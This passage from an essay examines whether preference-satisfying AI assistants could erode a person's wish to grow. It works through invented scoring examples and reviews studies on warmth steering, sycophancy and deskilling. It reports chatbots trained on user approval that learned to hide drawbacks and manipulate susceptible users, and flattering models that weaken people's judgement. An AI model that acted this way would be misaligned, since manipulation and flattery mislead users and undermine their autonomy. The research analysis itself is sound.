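The loss can also happen more directly. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant that serves his initial wish therefore makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, as he originally wanted, but is worried and disappointed. His original self would score this result 0, the highest score that self can give, while his new self scores it −5. The assistant satisfied his wish by replacing it with a more demanding one. A coach could do the same to Ruth by making her so dissatisfied with her playing that she practised enough to reach the standard she used to hope for.

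### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing one version of the person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version expect to do at least as well under the policy as if the system did nothing. "Pareto" adds the requirement that the system not pass up a change that would help some version and make no version worse off.

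ParetoUD works well when the versions of a person agree about what is bad. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer to have become a cook, the future teacher would prefer to have become a teacher, and undecided Taylor doesn't mind which. The case is normatively ambiguous, but all three think that staying stuck is worst. So ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career, but not to leave Taylor stuck.

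Ruth's two versions have no such common ground. If the system does nothing for five evenings, eager Ruth's total is 20 and contented Ruth's is 35. Constant coaching gives them 25 and 5, which leaves contented Ruth worse off than if the system did nothing. Constant comfort gives them 10 and 50, which leaves eager Ruth worse off.

Mixing coaching and comfort doesn't help. Compared with doing nothing, each evening of coaching gives eager Ruth 1 point and takes 6 from contented Ruth, while each evening of comfort gives contented Ruth 3 points and takes 2 from eager Ruth. If the assistant coaches on x evenings and provides comfort on y, eager Ruth is no worse off only if x is at least 2y, and contented Ruth is no worse off only if y is at least 2x. Both conditions hold only if x and y are zero, so the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Choosing the evenings at random doesn't change this,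 since the same argument applies to the average numbers of evenings.

Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD will often have this result, and suggest that in such cases people might reconsider whether to build the system. Not building it would mean Ruth gives up a teacher she currently wants because a version of herself she has not become would object.

One could reasonably ask why contented Ruth's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare their condition with two tests for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Both of the assistant's options pass this test, since contented Ruth prefers comfort to nothing and eager Ruth prefers coaching to nothing. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce the approval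 that would make it legitimate, and suggests requiring the person's agreement both before and after the nudge.

If Ruth starts out eager, comfort fails Pettigrew's test because she objects beforehand. Coaching passes because it keeps her eager, so she approves both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test, but it is stricter in Ruth's case because it counts every version of her that the system could bring about, including one that constant coaching would never produce. A narrower rule that counted only the versions who would exist under the plan or without the system would allow the assistant to coach Ruth. It would also allow the assistant to keep bringing Lena dinner, but would forbid it to start her lessons, because contented Lena would object to them beforehand.

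### A charge for becoming contented

The reply from higher-order desires relies on preferences about how a person's cognitive state changes, and none of these objectives uses such preferences. A reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) does not take such a change as an input. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their model can represent these preferences only implicitly, through the scores for the actions that cause the change.

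The model leaves out why Eager Ruth gives a comfortable evening 2 points. She may find such evenings dull, or she may enjoy them and score them low because she is afraid of what they will do to her. In the second case, she would be happy with an assistant that brought dinner without weakening her wish, but no one could learn that from the score. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from θ to θ′ directly.

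Suppose eager Ruth sets a penalty of 20 points for becoming contented. Under real-time reward, five evenings of comfort now earn 2 − 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 22 points and coaching earns 25, so the assistant coaches her. If it plans for six evenings, however, comfort earns 32 and coaching earns 30, so it comforts her instead.

One extra evening is enough because Ruth pays the charge once, while every further evening in state C earns 5 points more than an evening of coaching. Without the charge, the advantage of comfort over H evenings is

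2 + 10(H − 1) − 5H = 5H − 8.

That is 17 points for five evenings, 22 for six and 1,492 for three hundred. A charge of 20 is enough for five evenings but not six, and a charge of 1,000 is enough for 201 but not 202. Any finite charge becomes too small over a long enough horizon, as one would expect from Theorem 1.

Eager Ruth could instead set a penalty of 6 points for every evening contented Ruth spends in state C, which would keep comfort's score below coaching's however long the plan. But contented Ruth could respond with a penalty of her own, starting the same bidding war as between Bob's two versions, which Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting. Whether the penalty works also depends on whose scores the system uses. It would have no effect under final reward, because contented Ruth does the scoring and doesn't object to having become contented.

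Rewarding the assistant for the opposite change would backfire. Suppose contented Lena awards 30 points for becoming eager. Under real-time reward, an assistant planning for five evenings could coach her on the first, third and fifth and make her comfortable on the other two. It would collect the award three times, for a total of 31 + 2 + 31 + 2 + 31 = 97, whereas steady coaching would earn 51. This happens because the award is only for becoming eager, although Lena also wanted to stay that way.

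### Charges and constraints

A constraint avoids this weakness. If the assistant must never move Ruth from A to C, constant comfort is ruled out, however many points it would earn. The assistant then chooses coaching, the best remaining plan, whether the period is five evenings or five thousand.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over fixed penalties when developers train neural networks to meet requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. They say a fixed penalty turns such a requirement into a trade-off. A language model that should never give an unsafe answer may end up giving a few in order to be slightly more helpful. They add that a penalty is easy to relax without anyone noticing, since lowering it looks like ordinary tuning. A developer could remove Ruth's protection at five evenings, where comfort is ahead by 17, just by cutting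 the penalty from 20 points to 15, but would have to remove the rule "never move her from A to C" openly.

The form of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training systems under safety limits, smooth penalties usually match a constraint exactly only as their size goes to infinity. Suppose the assistant chooses constant comfort with probability p and constant coaching otherwise, and receives a penalty of k × p² for the risk of changing Ruth. Its expected score over five evenings is 25 + 17p − kp², which is highest when p = 17/(2k). If k is 85, the assistant accepts a one in ten chance of ending her wish to grow. Raising k reduces this chance, but never to zero. Eager Ruth's penalty of 20 points, which amounts to 20 × p, does reduce it to zero, but only for up to five evenings.

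A charge can be set without guessing. Ramirez and colleagues describe a method that raises the charge during training while the system breaks the constraint, and lowers it when there is room to spare. At six evenings, this would push Ruth's charge above 22. But somebody must first decide what the constraint is, because the method adjusts the charge to meet it.

That decision is harder than the arithmetic. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for true requirements, and think penalties may work better for soft preferences. If Ruth only mildly wishes to keep caring about learning, a rule that puts that wish above any number of pleasant evenings gives it more weight than she does. A rule against ever moving from A to C would also stop Omar's assistant from helping him think his way out of striving, even if he asked.

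A charge or a constraint could also take account of preferences about how a change comes about, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. It would then have to depend on the action as well as the two states, so that Ruth would lose 20 points for a change brought on by dinners but none for one brought on by an argument. But *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that deciding which changes an AI should follow requires understanding what causes them. Someone would have to supply that knowledge, because states A and C look the same whichever route a person takes between them.

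### What depends on the numbers

Comfort wins under real-time and final reward because contented Ruth's best evening scores 10 and eager Ruth's only 5. If eager Ruth gave coaching 12, coaching would win under both, by 60 to 42 and by 60 to 50. The result also assumes that the two score on the same scale. Dividing all of contented Ruth's scores by five would not change how she ranks the options. But under real-time reward, comfort would then earn 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, and the assistant would coach her. Initial reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD never compare one version's points with the other's, so rescaling does not affect them.

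ParetoUD doesn't always result in doing nothing. If contented Ruth disliked coaching less, and gave it 6 points instead of 1, the assistant could coach her on three evenings, make her comfortable on one and do nothing on one. Eager Ruth would get 21 points, compared with 20 if the assistant did nothing every evening, and contented Ruth would get 35 either way. So the prospects for a compromise depend on how much each version dislikes what the other wants.

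The failure of a fixed charge depends less on the exact scores. It requires only that contented Ruth's best evening score higher than eager Ruth's, even slightly. If contented Ruth gave comfort 5.1 points and an evening of nothing 4, a charge of 20 would still fail at 232 evenings, well within a plan for three hundred. The system must choose a version whatever the sizes of the scores, provided that eager Ruth puts coaching first and contented Ruth puts comfort first.

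This all assumes that comfort moves Ruth from A to C. That is a claim about people, and the choice of objective doesn't affect whether it is true. If a comfortable evening left her eager, no plan would produce contented Ruth, so that version of her would have no scores to count and no veto. The assistant would then coach Ruth even under ParetoUD.

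## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The calculations about Ruth's evenings assumed that an assistant could move her from one state to the other. Since 2025, researchers have run a few weeks-long experiments on whether real systems do anything like this to people. They found small changes, mostly in what people want from AI itself, but none of the experiments tracked a wish to grow.

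### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler AI

The most detailed trial is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers studied what happens when an AI behaves as if it were seeking a relationship, by joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding in people and taking an interest in them. For the trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

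Kirk and colleagues controlled the AI's warmth with a steering vector, because a user can undo a written instruction to be warm by asking for a different manner. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and 1, and randomly assigned each person one of five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

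After each conversation, people rated how engaging the AI was out of 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cool ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

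The rising ratings of the cool versions are encouraging for anyone who wants Ruth's assistant to coach her. People can grow to like an AI that doesn't try to charm them, and a developer who relied on users' first impressions would miss this. But the cool versions were only formal and impersonal, and didn't make anyone do work such as practising scales.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people can go on wanting what they enjoy less and less. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month with every version, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves 5.83 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship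 in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

For 23.0 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They sorted people only by the direction of change, so the group could include some whose liking fell only slightly. The pattern was more common among people given warm versions, by about one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one. The warm versions produced no discernible gain in psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact.

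These results complicate Theorem 1, in which changing a person is worthwhile if it makes her easier to please. Judging by their ratings, people became harder to please with a warm AI, yet they also became more inclined to seek one out. A developer would therefore see the benefit of warmth shrink if they measured it by ratings, but might see it grow if they measured it by visits.

Repetition may have caused the change, since a single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on companionship-seeking a month later, but comparing the two studies can't establish this. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the studies, and the single-session group answered after a month without the AI, while the four-week group answered straight after their last conversation. Some of the difference may reflect how recently people had talked to it. The same problem affects a test in which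 people could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. In the four-week study 44 per cent did so, and the odds were about twice those in the single-session study. The comparison of warm and cool versions within each study is sound, but Kirk and colleagues didn't question the four-week group again later, so nobody knows whether the 5.83-point effect lasted.

### Three weeks of flattery

The steering vector increased sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them, as well as warmth. On a standard test, the sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a similar link. Training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when the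 user had stated a false belief. So the people in Kirk and colleagues' warm groups may have been responding partly to flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about things they were doing that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three AIs had the same instructions on tone, so the main difference was whether the AI took the user's side.

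People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. People using the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others as before. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that it gave better advice.

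This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a preference shift over time, but the first survey asked people about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys that followed asked about the one they were using. The figures therefore show a difference between the groups, but not how far anyone had moved from where they began. That difference appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like a quick response to a pleasant product than a slow change of character. Intellectual humility, people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, is probably the closest thing to personal growth in the trial. After three weeks, the sycophantic AI had no measurable effect on it compared with the neutral AI.

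Another of their experiments may be more relevant to Ruth. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, and they expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort. A good recording could similarly leave Ruth feeling that she has had enough music for one evening and make the cello seem like more trouble.

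In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair it. They also trusted that AI more and were more likely to say they would return to it. The AI's replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect. These were intentions, though, reported soon after the conversation.

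### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Experiments can show how an AI's behaviour affects volunteers, but not how often people encounter that behaviour in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other AI models classify the conversations.

They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, or actions that don't fit their values. By values they mean the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and a value judgement is inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She believes the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking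 that economic needs should come first. She has the facts right, but her judgement doesn't reflect her values.

Severe cases were rare. The AI might severely distort someone's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the rates for value judgements and actions were lower. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

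All these figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. A doctor could abuse that position but doesn't do so just by holding it. Similarly, the researchers flagged conversations in which people handed their moral judgements over to Claude, whether or not they ended up with judgements they would reject. When they searched for signs of actual harm, they found people adopting false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acting in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. They found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could detect one only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

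The method is also limited in a way that matters for the objection, because it compares a person's judgements with her own values and so works only while she still has them. Suppose the contented Ruth asks for dinner and a recording. Her request fits what she now values, she regrets nothing, and a reader of that conversation would see a satisfied customer. The researchers acknowledge something like this when they compare the risk to the way people "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades, a kind of loss that a single conversation cannot reveal.

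In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People may enjoy validation and not notice the risk, or they may really want someone else to decide for them, which could be a considered preference. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that someone had acted or judged against their own values, but low ratings are expected there because those signs often included expressions of regret.

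### Training on approval

If people approve of such conversations, a developer who trains a model on approval may get more of them. Williams and Carroll tested this in 2024 with simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

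Williams and Carroll concede that this set-up was unrealistic. Their simulated users were language models, and in the experiments where the chatbot learned to single out susceptible people, the background information hinted at who was gullible. But the difficulty of fixing the problem carries over to real products. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the manipulation, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

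A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI withdrew the update. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

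Later work suggests that sycophancy often begins before models are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small models that learned from fixed sets of paired answers, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect when a company keeps retraining on ratings from its own users.

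Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also found that people's taste for agreement is weaker than many researchers had supposed. In three large preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and it was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before a question had a clearer effect, raising the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

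An assistant that knew Ruth well might therefore be more likely to agree that she was too tired to practise. It is less clear that this knowledge changes people, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations did not affect how much people liked it.

If much of a model's flattery comes from the examples it learned to imitate, removing the reward for approval won't remove the flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which 11 models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking, in 48 per cent of cases. A model could similarly agree with Ruth every evening, whether or not she wanted to practise, without any incentive to change her. This supports the less alarming branch of the objection's third premise, in which the assistant just lets her wish lapse.

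### Which desires the studies measured

The trials with human participants measured first-order desires, along with ratings, moods and some beliefs. People reported whether they wanted an AI's company, would take a problem to it or to a friend, would use it again, and would try to make up after a quarrel. Williams and Carroll, Yang and colleagues, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how models behave and didn't measure changes in real people's desires.

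Studies report second-order attitudes only in passing. Some Claude users who had sent messages the AI wrote for them said afterwards "it wasn't me", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict might. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from people who noticed ChatGPT flattering them. Some disliked the flattery enough to stop chatting with ChatGPT and use it only for practical tasks. Another warned, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." This describes disapproval fading, as the objection predicts, but it is one person's remark, with no later measurement to support it.

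There is just as little evidence of lasting changes in what people want. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect persisted for at least two months. The experiment shows that an AI can have a lasting influence on beliefs, probably a good one in this case, but it doesn't show the same for values. Their own results about changing values come from a mathematical model and simulations.

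None of these studies measured second-order desires over time, so none tested whether an AI weakens the wish to grow. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who, like Ruth in her first year, want to learn something and want to keep caring about it. They would randomly assign each participant to spend a year with an assistant that did whatever the participant asked, an assistant that also coached them, or no new assistant.

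Each month, everyone would answer separate questions about whether they wanted to practise that week, whether they wanted their desire to practise to overcome their tiredness, and whether they would mind losing interest in learning altogether. If their desire to practise weakened but they still wanted it to prevail, they would be in the unwilling addict's position, and a preference-satisfying AI would still have a wish to honour. If the second-order wish also declined, and by more than in the group without an assistant, that would be the evidence the objection now lacks. The researchers would have to test people's skill separately, because losing a skill isn't the same as losing the wish to learn.

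People may not like to admit that they no longer want to improve, so the researchers should also offer a choice that requires giving something up, as Kirk and colleagues did with the goodbyes. Participants could accept slightly less pay to have the assistant withhold entertainment until they had practised. If fewer people chose this, their wish to improve might have weakened, or practice might have become a habit and they no longer needed the help, so the researchers would still need the monthly answers.

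Answers also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes people who considered fewer factors in later sessions of a study, perhaps because their preferences weren't yet well formed. The researchers would therefore need to ask several rounds of questions before giving anyone an assistant. Suppose, with invented scores, that the wish to keep caring about learning fell from 70 to 60 among people whose assistant did whatever they asked, and from 70 to 66 among people without one. The assistant could account for only 6 of the 10 points.

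They would also have to decide whose view of the change to record. *Constructive Alignment* proposes asking whether people, judging by the preferences they have at the end, still endorse what has happened to them. The contented Ruth would probably say yes. It would be more informative to describe the possible change to her at the start, write down whether she would accept it, and show her that answer a year later. Taking the assistants away for a few months and then asking again would help show whether a faded wish comes back.

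Such a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found. But following that many people for that long is feasible, since *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) draws on a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries.

Even this trial would not show how an assistant affected Lena, who has had one since birth and so had no earlier wish to grow that she could have lost. Researchers would have to compare children who grew up with assistants and children who didn't, and few parents would let their child be assigned to a group at random.

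## Does sustained comfort weaken the wish to grow?

Until someone runs a long trial of that kind, the evidence on the objection's second premise comes from short experiments with AI help and longer ones with money. Most of these measured what people did, but the premise is about what they wish for.

Suppose Ruth has stopped playing the cello. She may be too busy to practise, or she may have lost interest but hope it returns. The premise describes a further loss, in which she no longer minds whether she cares about learning.

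A smaller change can still stop the assistant from coaching her. In the invented sums for three hundred evenings, practice beat comfort by 1,200 points to 900, with each evening of practice worth 1 point. If Ruth gets so used to ease that an evening of scales is worth −1, practice totals only 600. The assistant then orders dinner, although her wish to remain someone who cares about learning is still worth the full 400. The reply from higher-order desires fails here because other scores outweigh the wish. A different weighting could fix that, but not if the wish itself has faded, because there would be nothing left to reweight.

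### How comfort could do it

Habit is the simplest mechanism. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people, using small tasks such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to do two tasks alone or with a chatbot, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot for two easy ones. People who had started with the chatbot chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had started alone. In another of the experiments, easy tasks took longer with the chatbot, at about 70 seconds compared with 60 without it.

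People also underestimated how much they would rely on AI. One group predicted using it for 33 per cent of the tasks, while a separate group that did the tasks used it for 47 per cent. If Ruth is equally bad at predicting her habits, she could drift into a way of living she would not have expected. But the carry-over that Yu and colleagues found lasted for a single session, and letting AI do a sum is very different from no longer caring about learning.

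Ease may also make effort feel worse by comparison. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time. Working unaided then feels harder than it used to, so they hand over the next task too, which shifts their expectations further.

Comfort can also remove the reason to make an effort. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of a required programming course. Six said that knowing AI could do an assignment made their own effort feel less worthwhile. One of them, who found coding exciting, called it "kind of demoralizing" that AI could do in about three seconds what took her so long. Six students also wondered whether programming skill was losing its value.

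Using a skill is less appealing to people who no longer have much of it, just as playing the cello is less enjoyable for someone who can't play in tune. Five of the students described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available, and one said she would probably fail the course without it, although she thought she would learn more by working alone. Some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) could no longer start a project without brainstorming with AI first.

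The wish to grow also depends on seeing other people strive. One student questioned the point of working hard when classmates could get equal or better grades with less work. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Padivath and colleagues in which students who thought their peers used AI came to see it as normal, even if they had been sceptical before. This may affect Ruth's daughter Lena more than her own dinners do. If none of the adults she knows practises anything difficult, she may not learn that people do it for pleasure.

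These mechanisms all explain a loss of effort more readily than a loss of the second-order wish. In the interviews, nearly all the students said they preferred to learn through effort but were also tempted by shortcuts. Some used AI in ways they thought conflicted with their own values, which makes them roughly like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. None said that AI had changed those values or their sense of who they were, and some drew on their values to limit how they used it.

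This is weak evidence against the premise. It comes from 13 volunteers on one course, most of whom had grown up before chatbots could write a program, and people whose values shift slowly might not notice the change. Six of the volunteers talked mainly about grades and practical concerns rather than the sort of person they wanted to be, so they may have had little wish to grow in the first place.

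### A need is not a wish

The main theoretical argument against the premise comes from self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's theory of motivation. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, relatedness to others, and competence, or feeling effective in dealing with the world. *Studying Motivation in ADHD* explains that the theory treats these needs as innate and universal, unlike preferences that people pick up from those around them. If so, Ruth might give up the cello, but no amount of comfort could remove her need to feel competent at something.

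This gives the reply only limited support. According to the theory, people benefit from satisfying these needs even if they don't consciously value them, so someone can have a need without the desire that a preference-satisfying AI would serve. *Does need strength influence the impact of supervision styles*, a study of junior doctors, points out that the theory did not originally consider how strongly individuals want their needs satisfied. Evidence that everyone needs competence therefore doesn't show that everyone will keep wanting it.

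The theory also implies that people's tendency to grow depends on satisfying these needs. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes Langer's argument that people must keep acquiring and evaluating knowledge for themselves to sustain their intrinsic motivation, which comes from interest in the activity itself. If Langer is right, an assistant that did all Ruth's thinking would weaken her motivation to meet her need for competence, though she would still have that need.

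An unmet need might make Ruth bored and restless, and the assistant could then serve her present desire for the boredom to stop. It might suggest the cello, but an easy game that let her win would also work, because people can feel effective without getting better at anything that matters to them. Unmet needs also don't reliably push people towards something good. The theory predicts that some people will cope in unhealthy ways, and *Antecedents of Exercise Dependence in Ultra-Endurance Sports* uses this prediction to study athletes who cannot stop training.

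There is firmer evidence that people value doing things themselves. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain, comparing how people felt about creative work they had done alone and with AI. People reported lower intrinsic motivation for the AI-assisted work, felt it was less authentically theirs, and felt more guilt, shame and disgust about it.

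A defender of the reply can welcome the guilt, because people who feel guilty about how they made something still have standards for how they work. Watson would warn that the guilt may only be left over from childhood. The drop in motivation is a bigger problem for the defender. Carson and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which people who had used AI for creative work later lost more intrinsic motivation, and became more bored, than people who had relied on their own effort. In that study, boredom accompanied the loss of motivation, with no obvious sign that it helped restore it.

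*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people, contains a similar tension. Those who worried more about losing fulfilment wanted less automation, as one would expect if people protect the activities they care about. But those who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation of it. Using AI may have made them less reluctant, or they may have tried it early because they never liked the task.

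### When the help stops

Liu and colleagues tested persistence directly, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults. One group worked through a set of problems with an AI assistant that could supply the answers. They then lost it without warning and did the last three problems alone. The other group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on right answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. The table gives the average results on the last three problems.

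| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the early problems. Anyone with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers, so more people who were weak at fractions may have stayed in the AI group. When the researchers screened people with an unaided test beforehand, the difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The difference was significant again for reading, where they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

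How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the improved fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 per cent. Judging by the unaided test, the groups had started out about equally able and willing. But they chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the skipping.

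These experiments measured effort immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of help. A person can skip a fraction problem in an online study and still want very much to learn the cello. The participants also had no particular reason to care about fractions, whereas Ruth starts with a reason to care about practice.

Students who did have a reason to learn fared better. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They told the students that learning was the main task and tied payment to performance. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also rated the work 11 per cent more enjoyable. Those who mostly had AI explain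 things kept their advantage, but the small group who mostly had it write for them lost theirs within a week.

Other results on motivation are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 117-person trial by Fan and colleagues in which help from ChatGPT made no detectable difference to intrinsic motivation. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 per cent of the students surveyed said AI had made them more motivated to learn, and 12.6 per cent said it had made them less motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews that report a positive effect. However, students may be judging how pleasant studying has become, which could improve even as they became less willing to study without AI.

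A few people describe something close to a second-order desire that AI seems to have helped them pursue. Rhonda, a business owner interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), said AI was helping her become the person she needed and wanted to be. Her account strongly supports the reply, though it is her own impression of tools she liked.

The effect of help may depend on whether people see it as adding to their effort or replacing it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which workers whose employer had introduced AI worked harder afterwards if they thought it complemented their effort, but not if they thought it substituted for it. Incentives matter too. In an experiment with 558 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that rewarding effort cut the odds of using an AI assistant by 61 per cent.

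Today's assistants leave plenty for people to add. An assistant that is better than Ruth at everything, and will be for the rest of her life, is much harder to see as a complement. Short trials with present systems could therefore understate the effects of such an assistant, even if every result were reassuring.

### A thousand dollars a month

Cash trials last much longer. They also test the more hopeful idea that people who feel secure are freer to develop. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 who received an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. The payments raised their household income by about 40 per cent. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

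The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not rise significantly. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes, in either direction, in time spent on self-improvement, the measure closest to the wish to grow. This result supports neither the view that people would use greater security to develop themselves nor the view that it would make them stop.

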